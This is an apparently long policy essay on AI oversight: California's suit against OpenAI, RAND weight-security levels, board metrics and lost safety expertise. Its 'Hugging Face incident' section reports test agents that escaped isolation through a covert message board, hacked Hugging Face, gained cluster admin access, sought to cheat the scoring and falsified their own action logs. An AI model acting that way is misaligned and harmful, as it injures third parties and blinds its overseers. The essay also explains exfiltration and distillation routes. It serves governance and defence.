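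Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. The state says the company responded to subpoenas with some public information, its own blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the allegation that the company withheld details of "the full universe of incidents". The attorney general's office complains that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

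OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the attack to understand what its models had done. According to the Associated Press, he said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that depart from their instructions. He also told CBS News, for *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so.

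He is right that the problem isn't unique to OpenAI. According to Diario Popular, Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that four of its models accessed other organizations' systems without authorization during tests. But his reply does not settle the dispute about records, because a company can publish a thorough account of one incident and still refuse to hand over the file on 80 others.

The state is suing for unfair competition, which in California includes misleading the public, and for public nuisance. Neither claim depends on the new AI law. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. The penalties are small by comparison, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000.

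Supporters of legal powers can cite the case so far, in which OpenAI disclosed the figure of more than 80 incidents to an official who could issue subpoenas. But if the state is right about the withheld records, a subpoena can also leave officials arguing over documents for months. A standing duty to report each incident, with a deadline and a fixed list of facts, would leave less to argue about.

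### The case for leaving it to the companies

Opponents of regulation doubt that officials can use the information well. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who has since joined OpenAI, points to the Trump administration's nominally voluntary programme for testing frontier models. *What Should Be Done*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that in mid-2026 the programme quickly became a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, including the administration. The government had one Anthropic model withdrawn from public release over security fears and asked OpenAI to limit the release of another model to a small group of companies.

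Ball knew of nobody in the administration with experience of frontier AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models, had hired a director who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, but senior officials fired him within days. Much of its remaining staff was reportedly under orders to stop work. A developer that sent these officials a detailed report on its defences could not count on anyone understanding it.

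Legislation is also slow compared with the technology. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and colleagues, estimates that AI's abilities in cybersecurity double about every five months. At that rate they would double nearly three times between November 2026 and the start of 2028, when Illinois is due to begin its audits. Managers can respond within days, and Anthropic delayed its training run without an order from a regulator.

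Secrecy is a more awkward problem, because companies need it to guard against theft. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security details, so the public may learn least about model weights, the asset the law covers best. The EU instead has signatories send their full frameworks to the AI Office in confidence. The office can then check the details, but it also holds a collection of security plans that spies would want to steal.

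Disclosure can also penalize careful developers, because one that monitors its agents closely will find, and have to report, more incidents than one that barely looks. OpenAI's figure of more than 80 may reflect poor control, careful counting or both. Fist and colleagues want any new rule to avoid disadvantaging cautious laboratories or creating a regulator that somebody could misuse to concentrate power in a few companies.

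None of these writers concludes that the government should stay away. Ball calls the security concerns serious and wants a clear standard in place of unpredictable permissions. Fist and colleagues propose greater transparency to both the government and the public. Their objections count heavily against requiring a regulator to approve every model, but much less against requiring developers to keep records and report thefts. Officials would have far less to judge in that case, and even a weak regulator can keep a report until someone competent reads it.

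### Making disclosure work

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a long study of how to put SB 53 into practice, on 10 November 2026. The study, which Ziosi (2026) wrote with lead author Scott Singer and 11 others, defends the law as a response to uncertainty. Lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early, but they leave people exposed if they wait. The law therefore lets companies design their own safeguards, requires them to disclose evidence about the results, and allows public bodies to verify their claims.

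The report mainly recommends that California build up the organizations that can evaluate models, ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also warns that early choices, such as how detailed a framework must be and how officials sort urgent incident reports from minor ones, will shape the system for years. Detail matters a great deal for weights because an auditor can test a stated limit on the number of people who can copy a model, while "We restrict access to authorized staff" would be true of almost any company.

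The contributors' careers also show how hard it is for a government to keep expertise. Michael Chen, one of the writers, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. But another writer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has moved to Anthropic, and Ball, who advised the group, is at OpenAI.

Eight days later Newsom released proposals from a separate panel of four experts that would move California from trusting companies towards inspecting them. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), the state would set minimum standards for safety and security and require independent auditors to test models. It would license the auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or skill. The panel also wants California to consider assigning auditors to companies, so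 that developers could not choose lenient ones. Rif Saurous of the evaluation nonprofit METR had told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, down from 15 days, and would have to show that they can shut a model down. If a company refused to contain a dangerous model, the state could order a shutdown. Such an order could stop a model running on the company's own computers, but not a stolen copy running on someone else's.

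These are proposals, and the legislators who return to Sacramento in December 2026 will work with a new governor, Xavier Becerra. Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to discourage state AI laws, and Congress could replace them with a federal law. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who favours strong regulation, argues that a rule requiring developers to secure their weights before training more powerful models could win support from both parties (Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). He thinks it entirely possible that China is already stealing weights, though he offers this as a judgment, not a documented case. A bill would need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster and, if Trump vetoed it, two-thirds of both houses to override him.

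Even the panel's ambitious proposals would not correct the imbalance between the assets. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the panel would make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. It does not propose making them disclose how many of their safety researchers have left, or whether those who remain can still run the tests.

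## Can a board know whether the weights are secure?

Weights should be easier for directors to oversee than know-how or researchers. They are files, so a company can list every copy, and specialists broadly agree on how to protect them from ordinary criminals. But directors who ask whether the weights are secure will get a useful answer only if they specify the kind of attacker. Measures that stop a lone criminal may do nothing against a trusted engineer or a foreign intelligence service.

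### RAND's five levels

The usual measure of weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organization RAND. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at frontier developers. The study lists 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking a password to bribing an employee or breaking in with guns. It defines five security levels, each by the kind of attacker it should probably stop.

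| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls, activity logs, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, logs of all sensitive actions, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Tightly controlled access, software that lets staff use weights without copying them, two independent layers of defence |
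| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights kept off outside networks except when serving users, eight layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. If a company reports SL2, its board should know that this level does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a system at that stage. In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was not yet possible and expected that reaching it would take help from national security agencies. A first version of a detailed standard for that level, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in 2026, but a developer would still have to build data centres that meet it.

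The experts mostly agreed on the two lowest levels and disagreed more about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others called unnecessary or impractical. A manager who reports SL4 is therefore giving an opinion that another competent specialist might dispute. RAND offers the levels as a rough guide, not as a certificate.

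A rating also applies to only one system, and a developer has several. The developer may guard its main storage well but keep another copy of the weights on a research cluster with weaker controls. A thief would go there first, so the rating that matters to a board is the one for the worst-protected copy. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops.

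### Where developers place themselves

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 companies' published policies and finds commitments on weight security in 11. These commitments are hard to compare because some companies name attackers, others RAND security levels, and others good practices.

According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic originally promised to add stricter safeguards, including some against theft, if a model reached a certain level of ability. In May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic adopted safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Staff needed a second person's approval to access the weights, and the company began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held them. ASL-3 was meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and states that attack many targets at once, but not a state that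 singled out Anthropic.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the standard. Its list of attackers still included "internal employees", but it now excluded "sophisticated" insiders, which meant anyone who had access to the systems that process weights or could request it. The standard therefore covered only employees who would struggle to reach the weights. The change had some merit, because defending against a trusted engineer is expensive and a promise that a company can't keep is of little use. But RAND includes insiders in SL3, so Anthropic fell short of that level in an important respect. Its directors also had good reason to ask why managers wanted an easier standard a week before they had to meet it.

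Under that version of the policy, Anthropic was to plan security audits and share the findings with management. Managers would then decide how much to tell the board about a bad audit.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the old structure in February, under which Anthropic had promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other developers match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that ASL-3 protections still apply to Anthropic's models and must now cover insiders. Anthropic also recommends that the whole industry protect weights from insiders, including the chief executive, and names SL4 as the security level.

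The rewrite closed the gap for insiders, at least on paper, but weakened the consequence of falling short. Under the old policy, a director could ask whether a model met its standard, and if it didn't, the company had to pause. Now the company publishes a risk report every three to six months, and somebody has to judge whether the risk it describes is acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps these reports. Managers can still choose to wait, as they did when they delayed the training run.

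Google DeepMind's framework, in the version METR describes, refers directly to RAND's levels. It recommends SL2 for models that could significantly help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It recommends SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate the work of its research teams, though it says the whole field must adopt that level. If Google means by SL2 what RAND means, a model that significantly helps weapon makers could have security that is not designed to stop its theft by Google's own staff. Google treats the levels as goals and may do more in practice, but a director would have to ask whether it does.

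OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mostly lists practices, which for models with "high" capabilities include access management, several layers of defence, and audits. OpenAI left the safeguards for "critical" models, such as Astra, to a later update. Its Frontier Governance Framework is also the public summary of its security arrangements under the EU code of practice.

Other companies make looser commitments. Meta promises to protect its most dangerous models against theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Microsoft says it will protect high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insiders, which is close to RAND's SL3.

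Even before the companies agree on a vocabulary, a board can ask its head of security which RAND level the worst-protected copy of the best model meets today, and which missing measures keep it from reaching the next level. If the head of security cannot answer in a page, they probably have not compared the company's protections with RAND's levels.

### How long would it take to copy a model?

Larger models take longer to steal, which gives defenders an advantage. A model with one trillion weights, each stored as one byte (8 bits), takes up one terabyte. At 100 megabits a second, roughly the speed of a decent home internet connection, a thief would need about 22 hours to send it out. At one megabit a second, the theft would take about 93 days.

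A company can therefore stretch a theft from one night to a few months by capping outgoing traffic from the systems that hold its weights. A director without technical training can ask how long it would take to copy the best model at the fastest speed the network allows. The answer should be much longer than the time the company normally takes to notice an intruder. A cap that lets thieves finish in 22 hours is nearly useless if the security team usually takes a week to notice them.

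RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, and others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. They may disagree because a model that serves customers has to send them its answers, and any limit has to allow for that. If the model produced a million tokens (fragments of words) a second at four bytes each, both invented figures, it would need 32 megabits a second to send them. A thief who could disguise the weights as answers and use all of that capacity could copy them out in under three days. The company could split the service among many sites, each with its own low limit, but a thief inside several sites could take a different part of the file from each.

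The limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk. A thief might shrink the file before copying it. Storing each weight as 4 bits would halve the copying time, though it usually makes the model somewhat worse.

### What 20 caught thieves prove

A committee might prefer a direct test, in which it hires people to try to steal a dummy file. If they make 20 attempts and the security team catches them all, the directors would have good reason to be pleased, but the result is weaker evidence of security than it appears.

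Suppose the team actually misses 14% of such attempts. It would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 20 (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). After a perfect score on 20 attempts, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is therefore about 14%. The committee would need 59 attempts without a miss to bring that bound below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

Even those figures hold only for the kinds of theft that the testers tried. If all 20 attempts came over the network, the committee has learned nothing about theft by an engineer who copies the weights to a disk or a supplier who has a key to the building. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and that the defenders don't know when to expect them, since a security team that expects a test will be unusually alert.

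A failed test is more informative. One undetected theft in 20 would raise the bound to about 22%, but it would also show the directors a specific, fixable weakness. A board can therefore be certain that the weights are insecure but never that they are secure, because passed tests show only that a given list of attacks has stopped working.

### What boards and managers knew, and when

Weights have already leaked, though in the known cases nobody had to break into a developer's systems. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. The French developer Mistral shared a model with a customer, and in January 2024 one of the customer's employees leaked it. Managers at both companies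 had decided to share the weights, so a director who asked only how many of their own employees could copy them would have missed the risk.

In July 2024, the New York Times reported the best-known intrusion at OpenAI. A hacker had got into the company's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology from employees' discussions, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models and keeps their weights. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

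The board did hear about this theft, but it heard only the executives' account of how serious it was. Ideas are also harder to guard than a terabyte-sized file. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can reveal some of them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the team that Sutskever and Leike led at OpenAI, wrote a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. He said on a podcast in June 2024 that he first showed the memo to colleagues and managers, then sent it to some directors after what he called a major security incident. By his account, the human resources department gave him a formal warning for going to the board.

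OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for leaking information. He said the supposed leak was a document of ideas about safety he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He also said the company had told him the security memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal and disagreed with his description of its security.

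Outsiders can't settle who was right about the dismissal, but the directors could have settled much of the argument about security without deciding whom to believe, by hiring testers who reported to them. A worried employee's memo is a good reason to order a test. The board still needs the test because an employee sees only part of the defences and may be wrong about the rest.

Managers can also miss a theft that is already in their records. In May 2022, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began uploading confidential files about the chips and software in its AI data centres to a personal account. According to prosecutors, Google noticed only in December 2023, when he uploaded more. He told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and signed a statement that he had deleted them. After Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the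 head of a start-up, it searched its older network records and found the earlier uploads. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

Google is better at computer security than almost any company, but it took about 19 months to notice the uploads. Throughout that time, it could have accurately reported to its board that it logged employees' uploads.

Competitors can copy much of a model's behaviour without access to its weights by sending it many questions and training their own model on the answers, a method known as distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, so it could have passed for an ordinary customer's. RAND's SL3 includes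 a limit on queries per set of credentials, but a competitor with thousands of accounts can stay under it.

An outbound limit also protects less than it appears to, because a rival can distill the model from answers that leave through the channel the company built for them. The copy is usually worse than the original, but it can still give the rival much of what it wanted. Because the weights stay in place, a committee that monitors only the weights would find nothing wrong.

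### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several models could exploit flaws in software. It ran many copies of the models as agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. The agents found a way to leave one another messages on an internal service and got onto the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data and credentials. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

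OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed the internal service, OpenAI opened a security incident, but the leaders handling it did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. Staff blocked one route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. The tests then resumed, and within days the agents were back on the internet.

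The discovery of the attack, as OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* recounts it, was more complicated than California's lawsuit suggests:

- On 16 July Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken into its systems.
- On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.
- On 19 July an OpenAI alarm flagged odd activity on OpenAI's internal systems, and staff began to investigate.
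- On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and got in touch again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own break-in, and the two companies realized that they might be investigating the same attack.

OpenAI's alarm went off eight days after the attack began, and for a different reason. OpenAI learned of the break-in from the victim's announcement and needed the victim's help to connect the break-in with OpenAI's own agents. For three days, OpenAI was asking about the attack as a possible victim, although it had caused the attack itself.

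OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI would score the test so that they could cheat on it.

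Boards should be most concerned that agents had tampered with their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had made it look in places as if they had run a different command from the real one. The investigators saw only small-scale falsification, and OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately see. Even so, a company needs some record of an agent's actions that the agent cannot write to.

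The review had limits as a check on OpenAI. The three investigators spent six days on the premises and relied heavily on AI tools that they described as often unreliable. OpenAI set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for their experiments. The review did not cover the signs in May or OpenAI's handling of the incident, so directors can learn a good deal from it about the agents but very little about how OpenAI responds to warning signs.

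OpenAI already had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It covered many training runs and most of the coding that models did inside the company, but not these tests, so those alarms had not technically failed. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after improving the software with knowledge of what to look for. A director who had asked in June whether the company monitored its models could have received a truthful "yes" without learning that the monitoring excluded these tests.

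The people who had noticed something in May did not tell those who needed to know in July. If the leaders handling the incident had not understood the problem, the board's safety and security committee probably had not either. The committee oversaw the review afterwards, according to OpenAI (2026). Before the attack, it could have asked about the tests only if somebody had thought them worth mentioning.

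OpenAI has since tightened its rules. Staff now receive its most severe alerts at any hour and must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI has also isolated the weights of the models involved, though this took longer than it expected. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything using that family of models was shut down and the weights isolated, but six days later they found another version still running.

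Incidents of this kind also fit poorly into RAND's framework, in which all attackers are people or organizations. OpenAI had put the agents inside its own network, and they gained powers that few employees have. In 2024, someone planning a defence against insiders would not have had to consider such agents.

### Numbers a committee could ask for

Five metrics would give a safety committee most of the useful information it can get without doing the security team's work itself. But managers can make any of these metrics look better without making the weights safer.

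| Indicator | What it misses | How managers could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people who can copy the weights | Customers and partners who hold copies; software accounts and AI agents; people who can grant themselves access | Count only permanent access and leave out those who can get it on request |
| Shortest time in which the network would let someone copy the best model | Theft on a disk; distillation; parts of the file leaving from several sites | Quote the limit on the main connection and leave out exceptions |
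| Time from the start of an intrusion to its discovery | Every intrusion that nobody has discovered | Start the clock at the first alarm and not at the break-in |
| Serious security flaws not fixed by their deadline | Flaws that nobody at the company knows about | Extend deadlines, or relabel serious flaws as minor |
| Share of simulated thefts caught by the security team | Kinds of theft that the testers did not try | Choose easy tests, or warn the defenders |

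The Hugging Face incident shows how much the time to detect depends on its definition. If OpenAI measured from the alarm on 19 July, it took one day to connect its agents to the attack. If it measured from the agents' first known internet access on 26 May, it took 54 days to raise an alarm that led to a full investigation. In 54 days a thief could copy the one-terabyte model at less than two megabits a second. The committee should therefore write the definitions itself and require managers to ask permission to change them. It should also expect some figures to get worse when security improves. A team that starts searching its old records properly will find old intrusions, and its average time to detect will rise. If directors punish the team for that, it will soon stop looking and report a lower figure.

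The number of people with access is the easiest figure to check, because an auditor can compare the reported list with the system's permissions. It is also easy to misread, because cutting the list from 400 to 40 would remove most of the potential insiders, but a state would still need to bribe or threaten only one of the 40. The committee should also ask for the number of complete copies, including those with customers and cloud providers, and how many of those copies staff have physically or electronically confirmed in the past month. OpenAI's late discovery of one version suggests that the first honest count will differ from what the company expects.

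The number of overdue security fixes deserves the least weight. It is a fair sign of whether managers keep their promises, and a large backlog of old fixes should cause concern. But RAND expects capable states to use flaws that software makers have not yet discovered, so such an attacker could get in even if a company has no overdue fixes.

Test results should count most, provided that the committee chooses the testers and reads their report before managers do. Each quarter, it could pick one of the 38 kinds of theft on RAND's list, have it tested without telling the security team which one, and ask how far the testers got before anyone noticed. Covering the whole list would take years, so the committee should start with theft by an engineer who already has access.

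## Can a board tell whether safety know-how is being lost?

Directors can ask how many copies of the weights exist, but nobody can give them a similar count of what the company's safety researchers know. A developer can store its test suites, code and incident reports, and a new employee can read them all in a few weeks. But she may still not understand why a colleague throws out one test result in ten, because he has never had to explain it.

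### What documents leave out

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied how laboratories learned to build a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the laser in 1970, and its staff then published papers and received visitors from around the world. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. The equipment was cheap, and anyone who had built the simplest version could make another in a few days.

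Collins found nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories learned by visiting or telephoning one that had succeeded, or by taking on someone who had worked there. Four of the 12 knowledge transfers he mapped involved a person moving for a long period. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to work and gave up.

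Rivalry was part of the reason. Some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. But the builders also didn't fully understand their own lasers. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely, which another laboratory found impossible. A third filed its electrodes roughly to shape and a fourth used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of those lasers worked. An expert who tries to write everything down may therefore leave out something essential and insist on something that doesn't matter.

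Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), using historical records and designers' recollections. They summarized it for a newspaper in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of an American bomb. Soviet designers set out to copy it with Stalin's full backing and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans took to invent it. They spent much of that time producing plutonium in a country wrecked by war, so a lack of tacit knowledge doesn't explain the whole delay. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

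By the 1990s American nuclear weapons designers used computer programs with up to a million lines of code, but the designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed insisted that the programs did not replace human judgement. The country had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling fast as people retired.

AI safety research differs from both cases because much of it is code, so a second team can copy a test in minutes and run it. That is an advantage, but it also makes lost know-how harder to notice, because a safety test that has stopped measuring anything useful still produces a score, whereas a badly built laser doesn't fire. A developer also can't check its safety tests against a real catastrophe. Weapons designers had a similar problem after their governments stopped nuclear testing. Gusterson (2005) describes them trying to train a new generation to maintain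 devices that nobody could test.

A company that keeps its files and most of its staff is also much better placed than the Soviet designers were. Losing a few experts is more likely to make its team slower and less reliable than to force it to start again. But new models arrive every few weeks, so a team that needs six months to relearn a test will miss several releases.

### Three teams at OpenAI

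In July 2023 OpenAI set up Superalignment, a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites sources who said the team never received it. According to Quartz's summary of that report, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1% to 2%, according to a summary on daily.dev.

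After both leaders resigned in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team and planned to fold it into its broader research, according to a Bloomberg report that Goldman (2024) cites. TIME reported that Sam Altman responded to Leike's criticism by saying "we have a lot more to do". By August, Fortune (2024) had listed eight more departures, including that of Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who now does alignment research at Anthropic, so some of the know-how survived at a competitor.

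The promise was also hard for a board to enforce. It had about three years left when the team ceased to exist, so a director who checked only for missed deadlines would have found none.

AGI Readiness was a smaller team that advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for AI that could do most human work. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, saying he wanted more independence and freedom to publish. OpenAI said it supported his decision. The company moved the rest of the team to other groups, and some projects were to go to a new team, Mission Alignment.

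OpenAI had created Mission Alignment that September to promote the company's mission. In early 2026 it disbanded this team too and moved the seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and said he would study how AI will change the world. Any project that had come from Brundage's team now needed a new team for the second time in about 16 months.

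It is unclear how much safety know-how that last change put at risk. Data Phoenix describes the team's job as helping to explain the mission to employees and the public, and keeping the company's internal operations consistent with it. A safety committee should worry far more about the loss of Superalignment, because that team did technical research. The two decisions look alike on an organization chart, because in each case a team with a reassuring name disappears and the company says the work will continue elsewhere.

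OpenAI's safety and security committee could not have reviewed the Superalignment decision beforehand, because the board created the committee later that month. The committee existed when the company broke up the other two teams, but it is unclear whether anyone consulted it about either decision.

The Information reported in November 2023 that Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to its generative AI product group. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team earlier that year but kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. Specialists who move into product teams can pass on their knowledge to their new colleagues, or they can end up with no time to use it. A director could find out which had happened by asking, six months later, which of the old team's tests the company still runs and who reads the results.

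### Headcount and computing power

Safety headcount is the easiest figure to collect. A board could use it to spot a mass layoff, and a steady fall over several quarters would deserve an explanation. But the figure depends on whom managers count. When OpenAI moved the seven members of Mission Alignment, its safety headcount might have fallen by seven even if the company could still run all the same tests. Managers could also raise the figure by giving product engineers safety titles.

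The share of computing power that goes to safety research is harder to inflate than a count of safety staff, which a company can raise by changing job titles. Directors would have seen the Superalignment problem within a quarter if they had been shown how much computing power the team had used as well as how much managers had promised. A list of refused requests for computing power would be even more useful, because it would show which experiments the company had decided not to run.

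It also matters which total a percentage refers to. If a company promises safety researchers 20% of its current computing power and then expands its computing power fivefold, giving them exactly what it promised would leave them with 4% of the new total.

The share can also rise without any gain in know-how. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI extended the automated monitoring of its models. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If managers counted it as safety work, the monitoring alone would put safety's share of that computing at about 17% (20 units in every 120). The extra monitoring may well be worth the money, but it doesn't mean anyone understands the models better. A committee should ask for separate figures for research and monitoring.

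### Can anyone else run the test?

A more direct measure is the number of people able to run each critical test. Suppose a developer has 30 such tests, a different pair of experts for each, and a 25% chance that any given expert leaves within the year. If departures are independent, there is about a 6% chance that both members of a given pair leave, and about an 86% chance that at least one test loses both its experts. With three experts for each test, the chance that at least one test loses all of them is about 38%.

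These invented figures are optimistic in one way, because departures are rarely independent. Colleagues who trust each other often leave together, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. The list can also mislead if managers decide who is "able", because they may count someone who can only run the program and copy out the score the same as someone who can tell when the score is wrong. It also covers only tests the company already has, so it can't show whether anyone is left who could design a test for a new danger.

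The committee could check the list by asking a second team to reproduce a result and timing the work. If the original team needs two days and the second team needs three weeks, the documents may be missing something, but the delay could also come from a queue for chips or a manager who gives the exercise low priority. When Collins (2001) examined a long delay in repeating a set of scientific measurements, he blamed missing tacit knowledge for only part of it.

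The second team can also reproduce a mistake perfectly by running the same faulty code, and its time will look much better if it quietly calls the first team. It would be better to allow the calls and record them, since every question the second team has to ask points to something the documents don't explain. The company may learn more from those questions than from the number of days the second team took.

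The most demanding test is an exercise without the usual experts. An outside specialist prepares ten sets of results, five with a real warning and five with a fault in the test, such as a program that cuts off a model's answer before the dangerous part. The remaining staff must say which are which. A team that guessed would get at least eight right about 5% of the time, so a score of eight is fair evidence that the team knows something, though not that it would spot a kind of fault the specialist hadn't thought of.

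This exercise also avoids a weakness in Jonas Schuett's proposal for internal auditors, which is that they would need to know nearly as much as the researchers. An auditor who has the answers can mark the exercise without being an expert.

If managers announce the date, experts have time to leave careful notes, which can make the exercise too easy but gives the company a useful record. The exercise also takes up researchers' time, and a week's absence only roughly resembles a resignation, because an expert who has left may not answer urgent questions. A committee could reasonably limit the exercise to two or three tests a year, choosing those whose results would stop a release.

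### Is the know-how moving into the models?

Anthropic has begun to test whether its models can do some safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known faults in smaller models. The faults included deception, flattery of users and obedience to harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip, checked the score and tried again.

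Each training method was scored by how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result it closed. For example, a method that took a model from being honest 60% of the time to 80% closed half of the gap. The researchers combined several tests so that a method scored zero if it failed to improve even one of them, and they disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the original model on a separate test the agents had never seen.

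The researchers then collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, each of whom had up to eight hours to develop a proposal. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the people were paid $150.

A manager would be exaggerating if they told the board that AI agents now outperform safety researchers. The people could not see how their ideas had scored, so they could not use the scores to improve them. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck played some part. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero after the researchers disqualified those that damaged general abilities. Chen and colleagues therefore decline to treat the result as a direct comparison, and they note that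 researchers at frontier developers might have done better.

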